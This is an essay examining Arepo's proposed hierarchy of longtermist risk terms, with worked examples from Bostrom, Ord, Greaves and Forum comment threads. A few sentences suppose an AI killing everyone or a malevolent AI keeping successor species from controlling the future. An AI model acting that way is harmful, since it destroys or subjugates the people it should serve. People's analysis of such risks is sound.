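# Arepo's proposed hierarchy of longtermist concepts: extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

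## The older terms and the cases Arepo says they sort badly

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Longtermists often compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. By this measure, a one per cent chance of losing a future worth 1,000 units is as bad as losing ten units for certain. Over two decades, longtermist writers have developed terms for very large losses, including extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and unrecoverable collapse. They coined these terms for different purposes, and the terms do not form a single scale.

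In October 2022, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) argued that this vocabulary skews longtermists' priorities. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It was the first in a sequence of posts meant to estimate how much expected value humanity loses in catastrophes that stop short of extinction. The first post explains why Arepo would not use the usual terms, and readers who only wanted the model for that estimate could skip it. The second post introduces new terms to replace them.

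### The definitions

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). It called a risk "existential" if it was both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both parts of this definition and classified existential risks by their relation to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a dismally and irreparably flawed way (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them (subsequent ruination).

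In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

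"Global catastrophe" is a much looser term. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 volume on the subject, thought a disaster with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss would. They declined to draw a sharp line between the two. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the upper figures as the book's rough definition.

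Michael Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, tried to show how these terms relate. Extinction falls wholly within existential catastrophe, as does "failed continuation", which covers the collapses and dystopias. Global and existential catastrophe partly overlap. A pandemic that kills tens of millions but leaves civilisation standing is a global catastrophe and not an existential one, while a dystopia that its inhabitants welcome may be existential without being global, since it need not involve any spike in deaths or economic damage.

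Arepo objected that these partially overlapping diagrams imply no formal relationship between the terms. This is a little unfair, because the circles ought to overlap when one term concerns deaths and dollars and the other concerns lost potential, and extinction does stand in a strict relation to existential catastrophe. But the objection matters for anyone who wants to add up expected losses, because they can infer very little about how much of the long-term future an event puts at stake from the fact that it is a global catastrophe.

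### Two futures in which no disaster happens

A civilisation might live contentedly on Earth until the sun dies and never settle anywhere else. Arepo objects that this counts as an existential catastrophe under the older terms, even though nobody alive would recognise it as one. By Bostrom's figures, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10<sup>18</sup> years of life between them, while biological humans spread through the accessible universe would have at least 10<sup>34</sup>. On a total view of population ethics, which values a future by the sum of the wellbeing in it, the contented civilisation therefore realises about one part in 10<sup>16</sup> of the value available. Arepo strongly favours totalising views of this kind but does not want a definition to presuppose them. If everyone came to reject such views, and so saw no reason to spread, their change of mind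 would count as an existential catastrophe under the older terms.

Bostrom's text supports only part of this reading. Permanent stagnation depends on what a civilisation can do, and Bostrom adds in a note to the definition that a mature civilisation need not deploy its technologies if it could do so quickly and easily. People who could settle the galaxy but decline to are therefore not stagnant by this definition. They could still fall under flawed realisation, but Bostrom acknowledges that this class requires a value judgement, and someone who rejects the total view would judge differently. Aird also notes that one's moral theory affects which scenarios count.

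The complaint is stronger if the contented civilisation never develops the technology at all. Its situation then counts as permanent stagnation, which Bostrom defines by purely descriptive criteria, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever anyone values. Bostrom adds that existential catastrophes are not by definition bad. This keeps the scheme consistent, but it means using the word "catastrophe" for something that may not be bad.

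The opposite case is an interstellar civilisation that lasts until the end of the universe but whose people have poor lives. Arepo objects that the definition does not specify how much welfare must be missing before the outcome qualifies, and that it conflates the quality of future life with its quantity, which should be considered separately. Arepo classifies the case correctly, because Bostrom lists minds "far less happy than they could have been" as an example of flawed realisation.

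Whether the vague threshold is a defect is more debatable. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and uses extinction as the benchmark. In one version, which Greaves goes on to refine, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E[V | C] is its expected value given C, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α, allows that 50 would also be reasonable, and regards the looseness as desirable because the concept itself is loose. The formula also shows why anyone would put poor lives and early extinction under one heading: to someone who maximises expected value, a loss of 95 per cent of the future's value is equally bad by either route. So the grouping has an expected-value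 rationale of its own. It does not help a modeller who needs to estimate numbers of people and wellbeing per person separately, and this was Arepo's situation.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition of existential risk based on expected value in *Existential risk and existential hope* (2015), seven years before Arepo's post. Arepo also finds the word "existential" odd for outcomes in which everyone goes on existing, and Greaves has some sympathy with this point. On Greaves's view, though, the remedy is a better name for the broad concept, which would still need defining.

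Arepo makes a related objection to "suffering catastrophe", which Aird defines as an event or process involving suffering on an astronomical scale. A universe of happy people who occasionally feel melancholy about their ancestors would qualify under a sufficiently suffering-focused ethic, so Arepo thinks anyone using the term should state the ethic behind it. Aird updated the post in 2022 with a newer definition, based on how the suffering compares with what one would expect the future to contain, which partly answers the objection.

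### Collapse and the word "unrecoverable"

Suppose next that civilisation falls back to preindustrial technology. The older terms classify this collapse by whether it is permanent. The Forum's reference entry, *Existential catastrophe*, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that humanity can reverse is a global catastrophe. In a passage reproduced in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe "qualitatively distinct" from a mere collapse of global civilisation, but adds that perhaps we should view both as unimaginably bad.

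Arepo uses a dilemma to argue that this distinction is not useful. If "unrecoverable" literally means that humanity never recovers, humanity stays on Earth and dies out far sooner than it would have among the stars. Nearly all the lost value comes from that early end, so a permanent collapse is in effect premature extinction after a long wait. Hardship in the meantime adds little to the loss, and even a ten-million-year delay would cause little loss if humanity eventually reached the stars.

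Bostrom's paper offers considerable support here. Bostrom writes in one note that a cycle of repeated collapses is "not strictly never-ending" and finishes with extinction before technological maturity. In another, he observes that stagnation might prevent humanity from outlasting the habitable Earth, which has perhaps a billion years left. He also argues that the longer the horizon, the more likely humanity is to leave any intermediate state, either by reaching maturity or by moving towards extinction.

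The fit with dystopia is much worse. Arepo relies on Ord's remark that dystopias must eventually end, after which extinction or collapse is likelier than recovery. But under Ord's own definition, the loss is the dystopia itself, a world locked into a form with little or no value. Arepo also pairs Ord's remark with a passage in which Bostrom worries that exhausted coal, oil and minerals might prevent rebuilding after a collapse, which has nothing to do with dystopia. Arepo concedes one exception, a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death, but answers that Ord seems to think this implausible and that the case belongs with the earlier complaint about quality of life. The first answer relies heavily on a subordinate clause. Greaves lists a permanent totalitarian takeover among the standard cases that a definition must cover, and Bostrom suggests that surveillance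 and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

The reduction also leaves out timing. If a collapse this century led to extinction in a billion years, the collapse would be the event worth preventing, so planners would still need a name for it.

The other side of the dilemma is to treat "unrecoverable" as a matter of probability. This is the more natural reading, since survivors of a collapse couldn't know that recovery would never come. Greaves makes the same point about a dictatorship that merely seems permanent. But Arepo replies that every setback has some probability of leading to premature extinction, so the category has no clear boundary. On some assumptions, humanity's odds are already so poor that the present would count as unrecoverable, while some people think a single serious setback would make success very unlikely. And hardly any imaginable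 collapse would leave odds so low that a strict maximiser of expected value should give up.

A cut-off can hide which collapse carries the larger expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity now has a 50 per cent chance of eventually settling the stars, that a severe collapse would cut this to 2 per cent, and that a milder one would cut it to 40. With a cut-off at 5 per cent, only the severe collapse counts as unrecoverable. It lowers the chance by 48 percentage points and the milder one by only 10, but if the milder one is ten times as likely, it carries about twice the expected loss. This seems to me the strongest argument in the post. It holds even if "unrecoverable" is a meaningful term, and it implies that people who set priorities should not look only at whether a collapse is unrecoverable.

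### Covid-19, the 2008 crisis and the size of a disaster

Arepo was unsure whether longtermists typically treat Covid-19 as a global catastrophe, although it passes the threshold whether measured by deaths or by economic loss. By Arepo's figures, it had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths by October 2022, probably over 20 million actual deaths, and more than 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a qualifying event was also a pandemic, of influenza. Arepo's doubt is an impression, not a survey finding, and it reflects more on how longtermists use the term than on the definition.

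The definition uses a fixed dollar threshold, although the world economy grows. World output had grown about two and a half times in twenty years, so a loss of 10 trillion dollars around 2000 would have done about two and a half times the proportional harm of the same loss two decades later. After another century of similar growth, it would be a tiny share of output. The definition also sets no time limit, and many of history's worst disasters spread their deaths over decades. Bostrom and Ćirković could accept these objections, since they said that a precise cut-off was not needed.

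Bostrom lists "global economic recessions (even major ones)", which would include the 2008 financial crisis, among the endurable risks, those that humanity recovers from or learns to cope with. He describes even the world wars as ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Arepo suspects that a setback like 2008 carries some risk of premature extinction, however small, and that the standard terms discourage people from asking how much.

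Older writers had recognized that events could matter through their indirect effects on existential risk. An interviewer introducing Ord in the Los Angeles Review of Books asks about "risk factors", which would not end humanity themselves but could make it more susceptible to the threats that would. Bostrom goes further and holds that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. A recession could matter in the same indirect way. The older terms lack a common measure for comparing the recession with the collapse.

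Arepo's main criticism about priorities underlies both cases. Valuing an event's long-run effects requires estimating its size, in a unit such as deaths or dollars, and then separately judging how losses of that size would affect the distant future. A research field organised around "catastrophes" assumes that larger events are more likely to do lasting harm. The assumption looks robust for extinction, but it is less clear that a disaster with 10 million deaths is more likely to do lasting harm than one with 10,000. Arepo allows that good arguments for this may exist, but using the category assumes the answer before anyone has made them. Some correlation is plausible, if only because larger shocks strain more institutions at once, but its strength is an empirical question.

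### Maxipok

Arepo suggests that the focus on global catastrophes may be a form of maxipok, Bostrom's rule to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom offered it as "at best" a rule of thumb. In Arepo's view, it has since come to resemble an absolute principle, without any rigorous defence that Arepo knew of.

The texts support the first half of this claim better than the second. Bostrom repeats the disclaimer in 2013, but that paper's abstract calls maxipok a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns", so some of the hardening began with Bostrom himself. There was also an argument for the hardening. If Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, then lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million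 people. This calculation shows that reducing existential risk outweighs ordinary good works, but it doesn't compare reducing existential risk with other ways of changing the long-term future.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) take up that comparison and reject maxipok. They imagine a world government that would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a future without extinction is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, yet maxipok implies accepting it. They argue that the rule would be justified if almost all futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but they find the arguments for that view inadequate.

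Their criticism adds support to Arepo's charge, but it has a different target. They worry about the quality of futures that avoid catastrophe, whereas Arepo is concerned with setbacks that make catastrophe more likely. Maxipok covers such setbacks. If the 2008 crisis slightly raised the probability of extinction, it lowered the probability of an okay outcome by the same amount, and a consistent follower of the rule would count it. The habit of screening events by size excludes the crisis, but maxipok does not require that habit.

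### Recovery from what, to what

When longtermists discuss a collapse, they usually ask whether civilisation would recover. Arepo found the word used to mean regaining industry, something like present-day technology, or a space programme capable of colonising space. Some authors switch between meanings. By Arepo's account, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez writes of current levels of technology in a summary and of industry in the detailed discussion, while William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* traces recovery only as far as the first industrial revolution. An estimate that recovery is likely can therefore mean very different things. "Present-day technology" is also hard to define, since a rebuilt society would probably develop its technologies in another order. Arepo illustrates this with an image from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, in which traditional windmills feed electricity into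 local grids.

Arepo says longtermists should ask whether civilisation would go on to reach the stars, because recovery in any of these senses is not the goal they care about. A high chance of "recovery" can hide two difficulties. Getting from industry to a secure interstellar civilisation may be much harder than getting back to industry, and a rebuilt civilisation may collapse again, perhaps many times.

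Arepo had seen these points discussed only in highly abstract terms, which is a fair description of Bostrom's treatment. Bostrom already sets the goal at technological maturity, well beyond the present level, and names recurrent collapse as a form of permanent stagnation. He doubts that such a cycle could last, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur despite whatever each new civilisation learned from the last. This argument against an endless cycle leaves open how likely two or three collapses are, and how much each would reduce the chance of reaching the stars.

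## The proposed hierarchy and how it sorts the same cases

To estimate how much a collapse lowers the chance of reaching the stars, Arepo needed terms that refer to that chance. The first post therefore ends with a "mini-manifesto" of four criteria for terms suited to expected-value reasoning. The key concepts should have well-defined formal relationships. Categories should mark only differences of kind, as between plants and animals, and not differences of degree, as between mountains and hills. The words should stay close to ordinary use. They should also be precise, without suggesting ideas outside their definitions. Arepo expects the last two criteria to be in tension.

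Arepo tries to meet these criteria in the second post. Arepo says the specific terms matter much less than the relationships between them, and invites readers to suggest better names that preserve those relationships.

### The terms

Longtermist regress, a noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future, is at the top of the hierarchy. Its opposite, longtermist progress, is a noteworthy rise, and the other terms generally have positive counterparts too. Pandemics, economic turmoil and failing states count as regress to the extent that one thinks they lowered the future's expected value. Arepo intends the term to be this broad, which leaves open the possibility that longtermists should work on fairly likely, fairly minor events. Arepo sees no a priori reason to rule that out.

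A longtermist regress closely resembles a "trajectory change", a concept from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The Forum describes a trajectory change as a lasting change in total value at every point of the long-term future, whereas a longtermist regress need not last. Suppose the future holds 100 units of value in each of 1,000 centuries. An event that removes one unit from every century is a trajectory change and loses 1,000 units in total. An event that removes all the value from ten centuries and has no effect after that also loses 1,000 units, so it is an equally large regress. Arepo thinks people can use the two terms interchangeably in practice.

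At the next level, a contraction is an event that noticeably lowers the expected number of people who will ever live, and an average wellbeing decrease is one that noticeably lowers average wellbeing per person. Arepo uses "people" as shorthand for "value-generating entities", a more accurate phrase that Arepo found less clear. Arepo suggests picturing the number of people as the area under a graph of population against time. But that area measures years of life, so it is proportional to the number of people only if lifespans stay the same.

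Arepo originally presented these two terms as the exact components of longtermist regress, reasoning that total value is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. After a commenter showed that expected values do not generally multiply this way, Arepo reclassified both terms as heuristics. In the corrected chart, each term applies only if the other quantity stays about the same as it would have been, or falls.

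Arepo sorts contractions by milestones. A milestone is any recognisable achievement that seems essential to reaching astronomical numbers of people, and it need not be good in itself. One example is the start of the time of perils, when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not spread widely enough to be safe. Arepo argues that this period is almost impossible to avoid, because settling other planets takes far more energy and matter than building weapons does. Even in a world without nuclear or biological weapons, rockets that could carry enough mass for a self-sustaining colony could also divert an asteroid, as NASA had just done, and someone could aim one at Earth. In the third post, Arepo put the chance that a civilisation would develop such weapons on the way to settling other planets at over 98 per cent.

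A milestone contraction sets civilisation back past a milestone. Arepo considers such events unambiguously catastrophic and so also calls them milestone catastrophes, a name that is more intuitive but less consistent with the others. A sub-milestone contraction noticeably sets back technological, political or other progress, but not past a milestone. Premature extinction is the extinction of sentient human descendants significantly before the heat death of the universe. It is the extreme case of a contraction, since nobody remains to regain what civilisation has lost.

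After the correction, the negative half of the hierarchy looks like this:

- Longtermist regress (core concept)
  - Contraction (heuristic)
    - Milestone contraction, with premature extinction as the limit
    - Sub-milestone contraction
  - Average wellbeing decrease (heuristic)

Arepo chose this division to fit the model in the third post, and acknowledges that many others are useful.

That model describes contractions in terms of technology, which Arepo calls a "lens", a way of looking at the whole range of possibilities by one metric. A technological contraction noticeably slows or reverses beneficial technological progress. A political lens would describe the same possibilities differently. Technology is a suitable lens because populating a supercluster of galaxies would take a great deal of it, and losing all of it would more or less imply extinction. Extinction less clearly implies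 a loss of technology. If an AI killed everyone, advanced technology would seem to remain, unless technology is defined as the capacity of sentient agents to achieve their goals.

### The cases under the new terms

Arepo discusses some of the five cases directly, and the definitions largely determine how to classify the rest. Nuclear disarmament is a useful sixth case because it deliberately removes a technology.

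| Case | Older terms | Arepo's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contented civilisation that never leaves Earth | Existential catastrophe on some readings | Contraction, ending in premature extinction |
| Interstellar civilisation with poor lives | Existential catastrophe | Expansion and average wellbeing decrease |
| Collapse to preindustrial technology | Existential catastrophe if permanent, otherwise global catastrophe | Preindustrial technological milestone contraction |
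| Covid-19 | Global catastrophe | Sub-milestone contraction, if it lowered expected numbers |
| 2008 financial crisis | Endurable risk | Sub-milestone contraction, if it lowered expected numbers |
| Nuclear disarmament | No specific term | Not a technological contraction |

The prefix for a milestone contraction is the stage that civilisation falls into. MacAskill uses "civilisational catastrophe" for an event in which society loses the ability to make most industrial and postindustrial technology. Arepo would call this a "preindustrial technological milestone contraction", and admits that the new name is somewhat less natural, though more consistent. For a sub-milestone contraction, the prefix is the stage in which it happens, so one today would be a "time of perils sub-milestone contraction". Neither name depends on whether the survivors eventually rebuild, so the probability of rebuilding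 is estimated separately.

Under the proposed hierarchy, Covid-19 and the 2008 crisis fall into the same category if each noticeably lowered the expected number of future people. Deaths and financial losses matter only as evidence of this. Neither event destroyed civilisation's industry, but either may have prolonged the time of perils, leaving more time for a further catastrophe to occur. Someone who believes Covid-19 left the world much better prepared for engineered pandemics could class it as an expansion.

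In the interstellar case, Arepo imagines a stable totalitarian government that spreads through the universe and oppresses its citizens everywhere. This is both a technological milestone expansion and an average wellbeing decrease. Arepo says it could be much better or much worse than premature extinction, depending on how oppressive the government is. On a total view, Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, lived at a billionth of normal wellbeing, would be worth as much as 10<sup>25</sup> normal years, which is ten million times what a billion people would have over a billion years on Earth. If those lives were worse than nothing by the same margin, the result would be far worse than extinction. Arepo separately mentions the rise of a global totalitarian government that is technologically stagnant, which would be a contraction because it would keep humanity on Earth. The older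 term "unrecoverable dystopia" covers both regimes.

The contented civilisation is harder to place. Arepo's terms classify events, and a civilisation that was never likely to leave Earth has not undergone one. But if everyone came to reject totalising ethics and gave up on space, the expected number of people would fall enormously, so their change of mind would be a contraction. Arepo presents two kinds of contraction as the only ones, and it is unclear which this would be, because it would not take people back past a milestone and need not undo any technological or political progress. If staying on Earth also made people happier, the condition on the heuristic would not hold, and one would have to estimate expected value directly to know whether the change was a regress.

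Nuclear disarmament is not a technological contraction, because the term covers only beneficial technology. In a note to the positive version of the chart, Arepo suggests the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a possible marker of progress, and adds that any year of normal economic growth could arguably be one too. The word "beneficial" is harder to apply to technologies with more than one use. In a later discussion, Arepo cited the view of Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, that a permanent base there would be almost impossible without nuclear technology. If he is right, a ban on all nuclear engineering could be a contraction, even though scrapping warheads could be progress.

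### The new terms by Arepo's own criteria

Arepo aimed to follow the four criteria but did not check the new terms against them one by one. The criticisms below come from making that check. Neither Arepo nor the commenters on the second post raised them in this form.

Several of the definitions are as vague as those Arepo rejected, because they rely on differences of degree. A longtermist regress is a "noteworthy" fall in value, a contraction "noticeably" lowers expected numbers, and premature extinction comes "significantly before" heat death. Milestones look more discrete, but Arepo concedes in the third post that a colony's ability to sustain itself may be more of a spectrum than a threshold. In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Arepo (2023) also calls industrial-revolution technology tricky to define, and suggests testing whether the energy captured per person rises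 more than five times as much in one century as in any of the previous five.

The best reply is that it matters very little exactly where these lines fall. Someone adding up expected losses counts a fall of 0.01 per cent as 0.01 per cent, whether or not anyone finds it noteworthy. Under the older terms, by contrast, people may ignore an event altogether because it misses the threshold. Arepo similarly says that the exact definition of industrial technology seems unlikely to change probability estimates dramatically. Earth will become uninhabitable so long before heat death that extinction on Earth is premature on any reasonable reading.

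A more practical difficulty is that applying the terms requires forecasting an event's long-run effects. Researchers can count deaths to check whether a pandemic has killed 10 million people. To call it a longtermist regress, they must judge whether it raised or lowered the expected value of a future that may last billions of years, and two people who agree on every known fact about Covid-19 could disagree about this. The terms would therefore be a poor basis for a catalogue of historical disasters, but longtermists need such forecasts anyway to decide what to prevent.

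Milestone contractions seem to avoid this problem, since anyone could observe that a society had lost its industry, but they expose a gap in the formal relationships, the part of the scheme Arepo cared about most. A contraction is defined by the expected number of people, and a milestone contraction only by a stage of development, so a milestone contraction isn't necessarily a contraction. In the third post, Arepo allows that a society rebuilding after its first collapse might be more cautious with dangerous technology, and could conceivably have better odds than ours of becoming interstellar. If so, the loss of industry would be a milestone catastrophe that raised the expected number of people.

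Arepo's later work suggests this problem could arise in practice, though it probably isn't serious. In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024), Arepo reports that prospects sometimes improved slightly in simulations once civilisation had rebuilt to a second or third time of perils, though it might first have to pass through a stage with substantially worse prospects. Arepo generally expects the odds to decline as each civilisation uses up the most valuable resources. Requiring a milestone contraction to lower expected numbers would also repair the definition, but classifying one would then again require a forecast.

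The contented civilisation is the most awkward case, because the new terms largely reproduce the verdict that Arepo objected to. Its end still counts as premature extinction, as would that of a species that died out next year. A defender could reply that "contraction" means only that there will be fewer people, so someone who rejects totalising ethics can accept the description and deny that anything has gone wrong. This reply works less well for "premature", which suggests that the end came too soon and so fits poorly with the fourth criterion.

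Arepo later embraced the verdict more openly in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), which urges longtermists not to settle for a civilisation that never leaves Earth. The essay compares extinction within a few decades, survival on Earth for about 600 million years followed by extinction, and a long interstellar future. Arepo holds that the gap in value between the last two is far greater than the gap between the first two. By the essay's rough estimate, the long stay on Earth would hold about a million times as much value as the lifetimes of everyone now alive, but only a trillionth of what colonising the solar system would yield. A civilisation content to stay on Earth is thus vastly better than early extinction in absolute terms, but the difference is tiny compared with the value of the future Arepo wants longtermists to aim for.

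### The changing definition of extinction

Arepo repeatedly revised the definition of extinction, changing both the deadline and the beings it covers. The third post, as originally worded, moved the deadline from the heat death of the universe to the death of the sun. An interstellar civilisation that died out in twenty billion years would be prematurely extinct by the earlier definition but not the later one. The change makes little difference to Arepo's models, which treat interstellar civilisations as secure.

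The November 2023 update initially replaced "sentient human descendants" with "sentient life". Read literally, the new wording would not count a war that killed every human but spared mice as extinction. On 7 January 2024 a reader, Vasco Grilo, quoted both wordings and asked whether Arepo meant human extinction. The next day Arepo called this a good catch, expressed uncertainty about how the change had happened, and restored the earlier wording. Arepo later revised it again for clarity. The current version covers "whatever type of life you value" and counts as extinction any case in which that life fails to develop the technology to escape the sun's death.

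In a note added to the third post, Arepo explains that if extinction means no sentient life ever escapes from Earth, the model has to cover both humans who regain technology within a few thousand years and lizards that take tens of millions of years to evolve advanced intelligence. Arepo thinks it would probably be better to estimate a successor species' prospects separately and add them to humanity's.

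A similar question arises if a conscious AI replaces humanity. In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo lets users decide whether to count this as extinction, as lasting security or, less plausibly, as business as usual. This keeps a contested moral judgement out of the definition. However, two users who make the same predictions can enter different probabilities of extinction, so their results are comparable only if each says which kinds of life they value.

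## The coin-toss counterexample and the other objections

The most damaging objection concerned the top two levels of the hierarchy. Originally, every longtermist regress had to be either a contraction or an average wellbeing decrease. A commenter replied that multiplying expected numbers by expected wellbeing gives expected value only if numbers and wellbeing are independent, which they probably aren't.

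### The coin toss

The commenter compared trajectory A, on which population and average wellbeing are both certain, with trajectory B, on which both depend on a coin toss. Population is measured in "gazillions" of years of life, and average wellbeing in units per person per year.

| Trajectory | Population | Average wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for certain | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B, heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
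| B, tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B, expected | 4 | 4 | 7 |

An event that moves the world from A to B lowers the expected total from 9 to 7, so it is a longtermist regress. But expected population and expected wellbeing both rise from 3 to 4, so the event is also an expansion and an average wellbeing increase. Attitudes to risk don't affect this result, because the total in B is 7 however the coin lands.

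If N is population and W is average wellbeing, the general relation is

E[NW] = E[N] × E[W] + Cov(N, W)

The covariance, Cov(N, W), is positive if large populations tend to go with high wellbeing and negative if they tend to go with low wellbeing. On trajectory B, heads puts population 3 above its mean and wellbeing 3 below, and tails does the reverse, so the covariance is −9 and the formula gives 16 − 9 = 7. Arepo's original split left out the covariance. Leaving it out can also understate a future's value. If heads gave 7 people at wellbeing 7 and tails gave 1 at wellbeing 1, the expected total would be 25, but the original split would still give 16.

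Negative covariance is easy to imagine among the futures longtermists discuss. A contented civilisation that never leaves Earth has a relatively small population with good lives, while an oppressive interstellar one has a very large population with poor lives. A decision that made both of these futures more likely, and something in between less likely, would resemble the coin toss.

Arepo accepted the point and doubted there was any clean way to break expected utility into simple factors without strong assumptions, but still thought the two concepts were more accurate heuristics than dividing risks into existential and non-existential. The commenter agreed that the distinction makes sense for thought experiments, but thought it might be less useful in practice unless someone could argue that the correlations are weak.

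That caution is justified, because a contraction can raise expected value even if it meets the condition Arepo added to the chart, that wellbeing stays about the same or falls. Suppose the world is on trajectory B and an event replaces the coin toss with a certain population of 3 at a certain wellbeing of 4. Expected population falls from 4 to 3 and expected wellbeing stays at 4, so the event is a contraction, but the expected total rises from 7 to 12. The heuristic is safe if wellbeing is positive and the same in every outcome, because the covariance is then always zero. Arepo makes this assumption explicitly in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, which treats the quality of future life as a constant per person.

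### A possible repair

A different kind of average restores the original split, although neither Arepo nor the commenter proposed it. Instead of averaging wellbeing across the two outcomes equally, one can weight each outcome by its population:

weighted wellbeing = E[NW] / E[N]

On trajectory B, weighted wellbeing is 1.75. Heads contributes seven units of population at wellbeing 1 and tails contributes one at wellbeing 7, so most of the people who might live would have poor lives. Expected value now equals expected population times weighted wellbeing, here 4 × 1.75 = 7. The move from A to B becomes an expansion from 3 to 4 combined with a wellbeing decrease from 3 to 1.75. If weighted wellbeing starts out positive, expected value can fall only if at least one of the factors does.

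The repair fails when values are negative. If weighted wellbeing stays at −1 while expected population rises from 3 to 4, the total falls from −3 to −4 even though neither factor has fallen.

Even for positive values, the repair has a serious drawback, because nobody can assess the two factors separately any more. Suppose the heads population on trajectory B falls from 7 to 1 and wellbeing in each outcome stays the same. Weighted wellbeing rises from 1.75 to 4, although no one's life has improved. To forecast weighted wellbeing, a researcher would need to know which populations go with which levels of wellbeing, and could then calculate the expected total directly. Arepo had criticised "existential catastrophe" for conflating quality and quantity of life, but the coin toss shows that there is sometimes good reason to consider them together.

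### Total utilitarianism

Another comment on the second post suggested that the split between numbers and average wellbeing builds total utilitarianism into longtermism, even though longtermism is compatible with many ethical theories. Arepo replied that "wellbeing" is a broad concept and that the same structure could accommodate any concerns consistent with longtermism by changing only the label, to something like "average value increase". Arepo would have preferred such a label but couldn't find one that fitted the diagram without seeming to refer to changes in the average person's values.

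A new label would help someone who values knowledge or freedom as well as happiness, but not someone who rejects the multiplication. A person who judges a future by its average wellbeing, however many people there are, would value trajectory A at 3 and trajectory B at 4, and so would consider the move to B progress. The objection doesn't affect longtermist regress, since that term refers only to expected value, but it applies to contractions and everything below them.

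The objection is awkward for Arepo, who had complained that "existential catastrophe" presupposes a totalising ethic. Another Forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, makes much the same complaint about the older vocabulary. It describes technological maturity as a means to maximising the number of conscious beings, a goal that most people's moral theories don't include, and recommends discussing extinction and stagnation separately. Arepo's hierarchy separates premature extinction from other setbacks, but it still counts failure to spread as a loss of people.

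### Aliens, later species and lives worse than nothing

One commenter pointed out that human extinction isn't necessarily a contraction, because aliens might exist within our lightcone (the region of space and time that events here could affect) or intelligent life might evolve again on Earth. In the commenter's extreme case, an alien race would use every available resource to produce as much wellbeing as possible, and human extinction would raise both the expected population and the average wellbeing.

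Arepo called this reasonable but out of scope. Arepo said extinction could be anything from very bad to perhaps very good, depending on whether one expects our descendants to be better or worse than other species. Arepo also mentioned a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on how humanity could be alone in the local universe, but thought it left unclear how likely life was to emerge in future.

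The extinction benchmark that Greaves uses deals with part of the problem, because it counts only the value that would be lost with humanity. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and aliens elsewhere will produce 50 whatever happens here. The total is 150 with humanity and 50 without it, so extinction reduces the total by 100 and the aliens' contribution cancels out. But if the aliens would also settle the space humanity left empty and produce another 80 there, extinction would reduce the total by only 20. We can't learn from any definition which of these situations we are in.

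In an April 2024 commentary on Greaves, Vasco Grilo argued that another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve on Earth after human extinction. He assumed that the wait for one has an exponential distribution with a mean of 132 million years, which is twice the time since the last mass extinction, to allow for further catastrophes. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, the chance that no such species appears is e<sup>−1000/132</sup>, or about 0.05 per cent. Grilo concluded that human extinction would very probably not be an existential catastrophe unless advanced AI caused it, since a malevolent AI could keep any successor from controlling the future.

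The result depends almost entirely on the assumed mean. With a mean of 10 billion years, the same formula gives a 90 per cent chance that no successor appears. The 66 million years since the last mass extinction are a single case, and only an evolved species could have observed it. Greaves and William MacAskill regard the chance of humanity re-evolving as tiny, in a passage that Grilo quotes.

If Grilo is right, Arepo's chart contains an anomaly. The chart places premature extinction at the extreme end of contraction, but "people" is shorthand for any value-generating entities, so a successor species could replace the lost humans. The end of humanity would then be premature extinction without being much of a contraction. Restricting "people" to human descendants would remove the anomaly, but a contraction could then involve very little loss of value.

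The commenter who raised the possibility of aliens also noted that if average wellbeing is below zero, a contraction is an improvement. This follows from the multiplication, and Arepo replied that it was out of scope but did not dispute it. The issue came up again in 2025, when Michael Dickens commented on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that an interstellar future could be much worse than staying on Earth if it spread the suffering of wild animals. Arepo granted the point but found it hard to imagine people with such control over their surroundings filling the universe with anything like wild animals. Arepo thought planet-wide factory farms, or a digital economy driven by fear, could be much worse.

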